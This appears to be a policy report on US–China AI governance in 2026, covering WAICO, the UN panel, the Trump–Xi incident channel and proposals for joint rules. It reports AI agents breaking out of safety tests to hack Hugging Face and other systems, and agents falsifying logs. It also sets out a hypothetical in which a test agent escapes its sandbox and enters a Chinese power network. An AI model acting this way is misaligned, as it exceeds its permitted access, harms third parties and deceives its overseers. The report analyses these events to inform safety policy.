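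WAICO charges its members annual fees and, if the Council approves, may also accept money from companies, individuals and non-member governments. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so the organisation can start quickly but may have very few full members for a while. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026. Klerk, a Russian business site, reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. It gives the same date for the whole agreement's entry into force but names no third country that has ratified, so it may have confused the two events.

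### Development aid or a Chinese bloc

Xi called WAICO an answer to the Global South. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went to Shanghai to welcome it. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he argues that AI must not be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

Many members need help because they have few advanced chips and no frontier developers. Chinese companies offer them good models that anyone can download. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on one index of model performance, behind two Claude models, at a much lower price than its American rivals. Some members also see safety rules as a possible excuse for keeping technology from them. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that such measures "must not become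 instruments of denial of technology" (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026).

The aid is fairly modest so far. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) lists Xi's promises, including 5,000 training places over five years, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places average fewer than eight a year for each of some 130 developing countries. Blablová suspects that WAICO mainly brings together work China was already doing with individual countries.

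Others see WAICO as a bid for power. Michael Caster of the free-speech organisation ARTICLE 19, another contributor to the CEIAS collection, calls it a parallel institution that will normalise China's approach to AI, including state control of information. He argues that it would not have to replace any existing body, because it can train officials and set standards, and members can then promote those ideas elsewhere. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) sees a wider change in Chinese diplomacy, from building infrastructure abroad to remaking the norms and institutions of AI governance. In a passage quoted by India's World, Basu also blames Washington, which has been withdrawing from talks on such norms and cutting funding for its own cyber diplomacy.

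Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, warns of a "tech trap" worse than the debts some countries ran up under the Belt and Road programme. A country that depends on Chinese data centres, engineers and spare parts could find it hard to change suppliers. The risk is lower with open-weight models, because a user who has downloaded one can keep running it after a quarrel with Beijing and can switch when a better one appears. Releasing models openly also makes it hard for Chinese companies to earn money. Alicia García Herrero, an economist who also wrote for CEIAS, thinks they may lack the profits to keep competing.

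Aid and influence can go together, as they usually do in foreign policy. WAICO members adopting Chinese standards they had previously avoided, or starting to vote together on AI at the UN, would be evidence of a bloc, but the organisation is too new for either. It has little direct importance for frontier safety, since almost all its members apart from China use advanced AI rather than build it. Blablová thinks it could help by encouraging stricter testing of the Chinese models its members use, because the benefits would spread wherever those models are used.

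### The United Nations, New Delhi and the Paris Call

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts assess research, and governments meet each year for the dialogue. When the Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, however, the United States forced a vote and lost 117 to two, with only Paraguay on its side. China and most American allies voted for the appointments. The US delegate called the panel an overreach and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate.

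That is a strong reaction to bodies with so little power. The panel can only advise, and Magliveras points out that nothing under way at the UN can lead to binding regulation. American officials might answer that advice tends to become rules, and that a body will favour redistribution if countries without frontier developers hold most of the votes. Because the panel's role is advisory, China's enthusiastic support for it pleases developing countries without obliging Chinese companies to do anything.

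A week after the vote, both governments and more than 80 others endorsed the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated at the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Endorsing the declaration was consistent with that position because the text was voluntary and mostly about spreading the use of AI. The Trump administration will evidently sign a multilateral text if it promotes adoption and creates no authority. India also joined Pax Silica during the summit, which may help explain its absence from WAICO a few months later.

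Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries did, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The three American companies thus accepted commitments that their government had not. It is unclear whether France asked China to sign. China prefers to work through the UN rather than a small group led by a Western government, but the promises were no stricter than what Chinese officials say they want.

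Later that month Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States would oppose "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle AI. Daily Sabah contrasts this with the position of Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. A few days later Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework within a year, with independent oversight, which Trump had in effect already refused. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had made a similar request in October, urging countries to form a widely accepted framework soon and keep AI under human control, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. But Wang set no date and, in the newspaper's account, did not mention oversight.

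Trump had also rejected a "globalist scheme" at the UN in September, in the same week that his treasury secretary proposed an incident-warning arrangement to China. Roytburg takes this as a sign that the administration's public position and private diplomacy do not match. But the two may be consistent, since a president can object to a world body with a say over American companies and still make a deal with the one country that has comparable companies. If so, Washington's hostility to the UN process is weak evidence of what it might accept from Beijing directly.

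### A design for a UN system

Chinese officials talk about a UN-centred framework without explaining how it would work. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to explain it. Zeng Yi runs a safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh works at Cambridge University. They wrote the paper for the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation with close ties to China's internet regulator. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, several state institutes, and universities in Britain and Germany, but none came from a leading American developer. The proposal is not official Chinese policy, though it probably contains little that Beijing would object to.

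The scientific panel would first identify and rank frontier risks. Experts would discuss the routine ones, specialised organisations would handle those confined to one sector, and the most serious would go to ministers or heads of government. Later, the General Assembly would set up a platform to coordinate the UN's scattered work on AI. The platform would set standards and have "necessary implementation and oversight authority", and international conventions would gradually turn its standards into obligations.

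An appendix adds about two dozen mechanisms. Countries would monitor high-risk models and report dangers across borders. In an emergency, they could suspend experiments, halt a model's deployment, or freeze funds. They would also jointly manage computing power and chips, settle disputes through arbitration, and share technology with poorer countries.

This goes well beyond anything in WAICO's agreement or China's action plan, and would require Chinese companies to accept considerable outside scrutiny. The platform's authority would be limited, because the General Assembly can give it legitimacy but cannot oblige countries to obey it, and a convention binds only the countries that ratify it. If the United States stayed out, the platform would have no power over the companies that build most of the leading models.

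The design borrows from existing institutions, and several of them are weaker than it needs:

- **Emergency powers.** The model is the World Health Organization's emergency committee. That committee gives advice, which governments may ignore, and many did ignore its advice on travel during the Covid-19 pandemic. It could not halt the deployment of a model.
- **Disputes.** Zeng and colleagues admire the World Trade Organization's binding arbitration. But its appeals body has heard no cases since December 2019, because the United States blocks the appointment of judges.
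- **Loss of control.** One of the two precedents is the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed to stop the Soviet programme. The other, the Chemical Weapons Convention, is much stronger, but its inspectors look for physical substances.

Open-weight models would be hard to control even if every government cooperated, because an order to halt deployment could not recall copies already downloaded. Several of the companies that contributed to the report publish their models' weights.

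Zeng and colleagues also tie safety to access. They describe export controls as a cause of fragmentation and want international management of chips to make access fairer. This view of justice is defensible and would attract most UN members. But joining the safety system would then require Washington to negotiate away its chip controls in a forum where it had just lost a vote 117 to two. Safety and access can be separated, since a country does not need more chips to report an accident.

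Some of the more modest ideas borrowed from nuclear safety are more promising. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster. It requires a country to warn others when an accident might spread radiation across a border, but involves no inspections. Both the United States and China belong to it. The report also cites the seven-level scale that nuclear authorities use to rate the severity of events. A similar scale for AI would need no new institution, and would help even two governments that distrusted each other decide which incidents were serious enough to report.

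## The Trump–Xi dialogue and incident channel, May–December 2026

Trump and Xi restarted official talks on AI more than two years after the only earlier round, in Geneva. They met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI each time. The White House described the new dialogue and incident channel in only three sentences. The year's broadest promise, about military decisions, is not in writing.

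### Beijing in May

Beijing announced the dialogue first, on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun told reporters that the presidents had agreed during Trump's visit the week before to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not announced any such talks in its 17 May fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026).

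Asia Society took the difference as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two accounts of the summit and finds that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. A simpler explanation for the difference may therefore be that a promise to talk about AI was not much of a deal, so Washington had little reason to promote it.

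In May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about misuse of AI by third parties. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as saying that the United States and China would "set up a protocol" on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models".

Both governments had been thinking about Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities and only a limited release. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese officials first dismissed Mythos as hype or as a pretext for restricting Chinese access. Later they began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools and withhold them from China, leaving its telecoms networks and infrastructure exposed. Lee's account explains why Beijing would want talks about American models even while China was behind. In the same collection,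 Paul Triolo suggests that Washington should at least consider letting China use such models for defence. Lee and Triolo both work with Asia Society's China centre, so their agreement carries less weight than if they came from separate institutions.

### What changed in Washington

The worry about hacking became less hypothetical over the summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged a break-in at an Australian government data portal. Google, Anthropic and Meta reported that their agents had also hacked other companies' systems during safety tests, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, which cited Deutsche Welle.

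Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that his staff first tried to defend themselves against the American agents with closed American models. The models' safeguards blocked the staff, so they switched to an open Chinese model, which helped fight off the agents, Roytburg reports.

By September Bessent's focus had also changed. Washington now wanted the two governments to warn each other of dangerous incidents, a measure aimed more at accidents than at terrorists. The break-ins are the most likely reason for the change. Industry pressure may also have contributed, since the heads of several American AI companies were calling for a slowdown that month. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Security Council for shared incident reporting, but that was three days after Bessent had made the proposal to China.

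Trump took longer to persuade. On the morning of his September summit with Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He said this was China's position too, and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later, Xi stood next to him and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

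### New York and Washington in September

In July, outlets including the Washington Examiner (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026) reported that the governments were planning a September meeting. The meeting took place on Sunday 20 September at the headquarters of JPMorgan Chase in New York. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team, and Bessent came with Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative.

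The teams that met in New York also negotiate tariffs. Fudan University, citing Reuters, had noted after the May summit that the trade teams were coordinating the AI talks because they met often and had a stable channel. It expected the AI dialogue to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. However, Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026), a Hungarian report that also cites Reuters, says that in New York the two teams did not discuss the American restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The Chinese side had used talks about AI risk in Geneva and Lima to protest against those restrictions, so leaving them out was an improvement.

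Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. He also wanted them to develop a common view of their goals and the threats they face. The Chinese account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic praise. On the Thursday, China's commerce ministry called the meeting the two countries' first AI dialogue, which explains why both governments wrote of a "next" exchange in the texts they published after the summit.

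Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains the full Chinese text. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet's sentences on AI, and Segye Ilbo's *트럼프·시진핑, AI대화 구축 합의…"국제수로 통행료 안 돼* (2026) summarizes the rest of the fact sheet at length in Korean.

| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
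|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The countries "established" them | The countries "agree on the establishment of" them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warning channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
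| Terminology | The presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | No agreement on terms |
| Armed forces | Trump favours arms control talks with Russia and China; no memorandum in the Korean summary | The two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible |

Apart from the names, the two documents' sentences on AI are almost identical. Some other passages differ more. On Iran, for example, the White House wrote that the country could never have a nuclear weapon, while Beijing wrote only that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop one. The close match on AI suggests that officials negotiated those sentences together, which they had evidently not done after Woodside in 2023.

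The terminology is mostly Trump's personal preference. He wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept using its own. The difference could cause trouble later. Outside the Trump administration, "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people, so a future American official could argue that an ordinary AI agent hacking a hospital was not an "SI incident". A Chinese official could read "AI incidents" broadly enough to include a driverless car crash. The administration uses SI for all AI, so it probably doesn't intend to exclude ordinary systems, but neither text contains a definition that would settle which incidents count.

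"Established" and "agree on the establishment of" differ little in practice, because both governments counted New York as an exchange. The deadlines differ slightly more, since the American one allowed a meeting in October and the Chinese one required a meeting in November.

The most substantial difference is over the armed forces. A memorandum on crisis communication would matter if an AI incident hit a military network, because officers might use a military line while civilians used the new AI channel, and the two groups might give different accounts. Neither text explains how the two lines would work together.

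Trump remained cautious after Xi went home. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country in the lead does not open up to the other. He put the American lead at a year or more, longer than most published estimates. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's (2026) *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

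### Shenzhen in November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", and to discuss how to keep human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Exchanging test methods was a more ambitious aim than any in the September texts, and a surprising one for an administration whose president had said he was "not looking to open it up".

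Six days later the Commerce Department announced its restrictions on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Xi nonetheless greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other leader. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. China also announced that both countries had pledged more cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, says the White House had not yet published its own account.

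The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made with AI, and Trump told reporters at the White House that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi were going to create "joint guardrails". That was a clear change from September. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them, and linked the announcement to growing technology outages at home. "Guardrails" is also an awkward word to use with Beijing, whose officials had objected to it throughout the Biden years.

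VOA found that no written statement released after the talks contained the understanding on military decisions. The understanding therefore rests on Bessent's description, which varied during a single television appearance. *Trump and Xi agreed that military AI decisions 'should involve humans'* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes him first on "any military decisions", then on "major military actions", and finally as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

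These promises are different. Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would be too slow. Such a gun would seem to break a rule covering any military decision, but not one covering major operations. A commander who launches a swarm of drones and lets them choose their own targets would satisfy the last version, since a human was involved in the launch.

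The Shenzhen understanding is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is weaker in other respects. In Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed human "control" and both governments published the sentence, whereas Bessent spoke of humans being "involved". Xi's general remarks about human control are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their opponents. He thinks that without defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

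It was still unclear in early December whether the exchange due in November had taken place. If the two governments count the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen, it did, and The Korea Times had assumed in September that this was what the White House meant. But two presidents talking over lunch cannot compare methods for testing models, which was what Bessent had said he expected. If the dialogue means a meeting of officials with an agenda, there is no public sign of a second one. On 23 November the Brookings Institution was still asking, in the title of an online event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026)

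### If an American agent entered a Chinese power network

A hypothetical incident illustrates what the channel could do. On a Saturday, an American company is testing an AI agent by having it attack a copy of a power company's network that is sealed off from the internet. The agent finds a way out, looks for a target that matches its instructions, and breaks into the real network of a power company in Wuhan, China.

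If engineers in Wuhan noticed an intruder working from American servers, they would probably report it to the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the security of company networks. The Ministry of State Security would want to know whether a foreign government was responsible. Officials could establish where the traffic came from and what the intruder accessed, but not who intended the intrusion. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University warns that officials could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation because the major powers trust each other so little.

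Only the American company can know that it was an accident, and it may not know yet. Someone has to read the agent's logs, understand them and tell the government. The report could go to CISA (the civilian cybersecurity agency), the National Security Agency (NSA), the White House cyber office or CAISI. The warning then has to reach whoever can contact Beijing. That might be the Treasury, since Bessent proposed the channel, and He Lifeng's office might receive the message in Beijing. China's foreign ministry also has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The published texts name none of these American or Chinese offices and officials.

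EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent said each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. So if an incident involves an American model, Washington should warn Beijing. If Chinese engineers detect the incident first, Beijing could presumably use the channel to ask for an explanation, but nothing published obliges Washington to give one.

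Once the two sides are talking, the Americans could offer the company's logs, which should match the times and addresses recorded in Wuhan. A match would show which agent broke in. It would be weaker evidence of innocence, because the logs would come from the accused, and an intelligence agency could disguise an attack as a company's test. OpenAI's agents had also falsified logs at Hugging Face. Helping to stop the attack would be better evidence. The Americans could shut the agent down and tell the Chinese which stolen passwords to cancel and which addresses to block, which a real attacker would be reluctant to do.

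The timing of the warning would also be evidence. Suppose that Chinese officials start out thinking an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose too that Washington would send a prompt warning after 80 per cent of accidents, and would send a false one to cover 10 per cent of real attacks. (All these figures are made up.) If a warning arrives, the chance that this is an attack falls from a half to:

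0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 11 per cent

If none arrives, it rises to:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82 per cent

When the channel usually works, silence therefore suggests an attack, even though the most common innocent reason for silence is that the company has not noticed what its agent is doing. If warnings followed only 30 per cent of accidents, and Beijing knew it, the chance that silence meant an attack would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56 per cent. That is less alarming, but most accidents would then happen without a warning to reassure Beijing. The channel therefore depends on how quickly companies spot and report their own runaway agents, but the agreement between the governments does not mention companies.

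It also does not define an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked AFP whether the term covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In New York, Bessent had spoken of threats to national security, but neither September text includes that threshold. The agent in Wuhan might copy some files and leave the power supply alone. American officials could reasonably decide that this was too minor to report, even if Chinese officials, with equally good reason, could be furious when they discovered the intrusion.

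The new texts also set no deadline beyond "prompt". The military line set up in 2008 allows 48 hours or more for a reply, and a power cut could last two days in that time. China has also left several urgent American calls unanswered, and the new texts don't oblige either side to answer. If a criminal in a third country downloaded an open-weight Chinese model and used it to break into an American utility, the model's developer would have no way of knowing and Beijing would have nothing to report.

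Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, called a hotline "a step in the right direction" but said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The logs and the offer of help partly address this problem, and both would work better if officials agreed in advance what to send.

### Expertise without authority

The Wuhan warning had to pass through so many offices because, as Asia Society argued before the September summit, neither country has a single body that both understands frontier models and has the power to act. Asia Society calls this the expertise–authority gap. The main agencies divide roughly as follows.

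| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | CAISI; the Department of Energy's laboratories for nuclear risks | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other members of CnAISDA |
| Security and intelligence | NSA, CISA, White House cyber office | Ministries of state security and public security, the armed forces |
| Regulation and industry | Commerce Department | Internet regulator, industry and science ministries, economic planning agency |
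| Diplomacy | State Department, Treasury | Foreign and commerce ministries |
| Access to the top leader | Bessent | Cai Qi, Ding Xuexiang, He Lifeng |

CAISI has the largest pool of testing expertise in the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI all let it test their models, but it cannot stop a release. It has also had little political protection. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. The NSA has far more influence and considerable expertise, but an intelligence agency is an unlikely partner for Chinese scientists. Bessent has the president's confidence, but his staff is small and has many other responsibilities.

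On the Chinese side, the internet regulator decides which AI services can launch, and the economic planning agency has growing influence over the industry, but neither specialises in frontier risks. The laboratories that test models have no authority to give orders. One of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on an American trade blacklist, so inviting it would be awkward. The foreign ministry can negotiate principles but lacks the rank to direct the planning agency or the armed forces. Vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the talks in New York, is responsible for finance and trade, while another vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, is closer to the internet regulator.

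The choice of negotiators in September fits this analysis. Bessent and He can both reach their presidents, but neither runs an organisation that tests AI. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would need CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has disagreed with him about selling chips to China. Staff turnover adds to the difficulty. Asia Society described the national cyber director's office as making a "major power play" to lead on frontier models, but by November Trump had replaced the director.

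The gap matters more for comparing test results than for passing on warnings. Comparing results takes specialists on both sides, who would soon disagree over access to models. Chinese researchers argue that nobody can assess a model's safety without access to it, which can sound in Washington like a request for American technology. A warning requires less, because the company supplies the facts and the official who passes them on needs only a telephone number and permission to use it. The gap is therefore a good explanation for slow progress on testing, but it does not justify the channel's continued lack of published contact points. Asia Society adds that mistrust remains fundamental, and a single powerful AI agency in each capital would not remove it.

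### A real start or a gesture

CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* judged the September summit "marked more by pomp than substance". After Shenzhen, Zhu Feng, a dean at Nanjing University, said that diplomacy between presidents was unlikely to change the relationship in substance. The channel's remaining gaps support both judgments. For example, it has no named duty officer, though a government that urgently wanted to hear about runaway agents could have appointed one quickly.

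The best evidence on the other side is that the talks continued even though, between early September and late November, Washington accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, imposed sanctions and cut off access to rented chips. Beijing had suspended contact over less in earlier years, but this time Xi pledged more cooperation on AI on the day the new chip rule took effect. The idea of a channel also came from Washington, under a president who rejects almost every other form of international AI governance.

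Another explanation for Beijing's patience is that it wants to please Trump. Alicia García Herrero, the economist who wrote about WAICO, told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls, and AI talks that require no concessions are an easy way to do that. Kyle Chan of Brookings says Trump feels able to approve talks because he is confident the US is ahead. If both are right, the dialogue depends on Trump keeping that confidence and Xi continuing to need him. Chan still thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

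Analysts quoted by CBS News claimed more modestly that the working groups in the September agreements can stop disputes from escalating. That is plausible for trade, where the new boards have staff, an agenda and $30 billion of goods to negotiate over. The AI dialogue has had only one confirmed meeting of officials. It is a start in that both governments have agreed, in nearly the same words, to build something. They could finish the simplest part, a list of contacts and a test message, without either side making concessions.

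The two sides may not have long. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were in charge, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research told CNA that this leaves Trump less room to deliver on his promises. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and the trade truce that brought their negotiators together expires on 10 January 2027.

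## What a joint agreement would have to contain, 2025–2026

Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but did not agree on any rules for the technology. Scientists, companies and campaigners have suggested many. On 23 September, the day before the two presidents met, the UN Security Council heard suggestions from Altman, Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Other proposals go much further, up to a worldwide ban on training large new models.

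The Security Council can issue orders that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. Council members also disagreed about who should make rules for AI. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, France wanted countries to write them together at the UN, while Russia said each state should decide on its own controls. The United States and China could reach an agreement between themselves without needing other countries to sign, but what each would have to concede would depend on which proposal they chose.

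### Incident reports

The least demanding proposal is a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Bengio asked for both, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman also wanted a fast way to classify incidents, and secure channels through which governments, technical experts and critical infrastructure operators could share newly discovered weaknesses. The US–China incident channel has no published definition of an incident, so agreeing on one would fill one of the channel's largest gaps.

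The definition of an incident would have to settle borderline cases. In the break-in at an Australian government website, an OpenAI agent read files, some of them non-public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. A definition that required damage might exclude this incident, while one that included any unauthorised access would also require officials to report a great many trivial events.

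Each government would presumably collect incident reports from its own developers and pass the serious ones to the other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants Congress to legislate on incident reporting, which would give the US government more reports to share. Under such a law, a company that hid an incident could be fined. Neither Bengio's nor Altman's proposal, as reported, includes a penalty for a government that hides one, though it would lose credibility if the other government found out.

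A joint agreement would not require either country to stop building anything, but both would lose some secrecy. An honest account of how an unreleased model escaped from a test would show a rival what the model can do, and American companies probably have more such models to hide. The Chinese government would have to admit accidents quickly, which it failed to do with SARS.

### Common tests and forbidden uses

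Altman asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Amodei wanted governments to be able to assess the models and check each other's commitments. The need is fairly clear in biology. IFP cites research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

CAISI and the Chinese institutes in CnAISDA could each test their own country's models by an agreed method and compare the results. Testing alone would not restrict developers, so the two governments would also have to agree on which results would require a developer to add safeguards or hold the model back. Each government would have to enforce that requirement at home, and neither testing body has the power to do so.

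The same test would be harder on most Chinese developers because they release their models' weights. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and still sell access. Users can remove filters from an open-weight model, so its developer might have to keep the weights private. The United States would give up more secrecy, since its security agencies use a classified test of hacking ability. A detailed test of weapons knowledge can also teach its readers about weapons. The two sides could share their scoring methods and keep the questions secret, but then neither would know whether the other's questions were hard enough.

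Amodei's plan begins with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. This would require almost nothing new of the two governments, because both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans the weapons however they are designed. A new ban would matter mainly if it obliged each country to make its AI developers block requests for help with such weapons from everyone else. It would also share the convention's weakness, the lack of inspections.

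Other bans would require bigger concessions. A plan by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, includes a promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or election systems. Both armed forces would give up an option they might want in a war. A victim would also struggle to prove a breach, because it would have to show who attacked and that the attack was AI-driven.

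### Slowing automated research

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and IFP later counted over 1,300.

Employees of frontier AI labs argued in an open letter that AI companies were close to automating their own research, that the resulting systems might improve faster than people could understand or control them, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For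 Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

The Decoder notes that the letter calls for the ability to brake if necessary, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree with one another. Amodei signed it. OpenAI issued a supportive statement as a company, Mowshowitz reports, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) adds that the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. The letter attracted so many people partly because it left out the hard questions, such as how fast is too fast and who decides.

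IFP found reasonable evidence that AI is taking over AI research. In one open-ended safety project, Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent improvement, against 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. But in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks still showed no recent acceleration in overall AI capabilities. IFP concluded that the dangers were plausible but hard to measure, and that governments should prepare without slowing anything yet.

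Its version of pacing has an "if-then" form. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were dangerous and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and chips to other work, such as making models safer or putting existing ones to use. IFP gives some illustrations of what a threshold might be:

- an AI system finds an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption;
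- someone uses AI to design and make an effective biological weapon cheaply, with equipment anyone can buy;
- misbehaving models cause more than a set amount of harm over a given period.

These thresholds could be triggered too late, because each describes something that has already happened. In IFP's most worrying scenario, large jumps in ability arrive every week or even every day, so officials from the two rival governments would need to agree on their response well beforehand.

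IFP recommends that the US–China dialogue start with two tasks. The governments would draw up compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated research, and discuss which verification technologies to use and whether to audit each other or bring in a third party. IFP proposes no penalty for a breach, and it acknowledges that each country might be tempted to claim it was managing the risk while doing nothing. It also wants tighter chip controls, which would make the dialogue less attractive to Beijing.

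Amodei and Altman have made more specific proposals since. In November Amodei called for American legislation that would let the government block risky training and make developers wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next. A waiting period is simple to explain and lets the company sell the model in the meantime. But if each wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese companies did not wait, three generations of models would use up the eight-month lead that IFP estimates. Washington could accept the rule much more easily if Beijing had the same one. By adopting it, China would give up the chance to use automated research to catch up quickly.

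Altman told the Security Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. At the end of November he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. His objection is serious for an agreement with China, because a government that suspected the other of gaming the score would get little reassurance from it.

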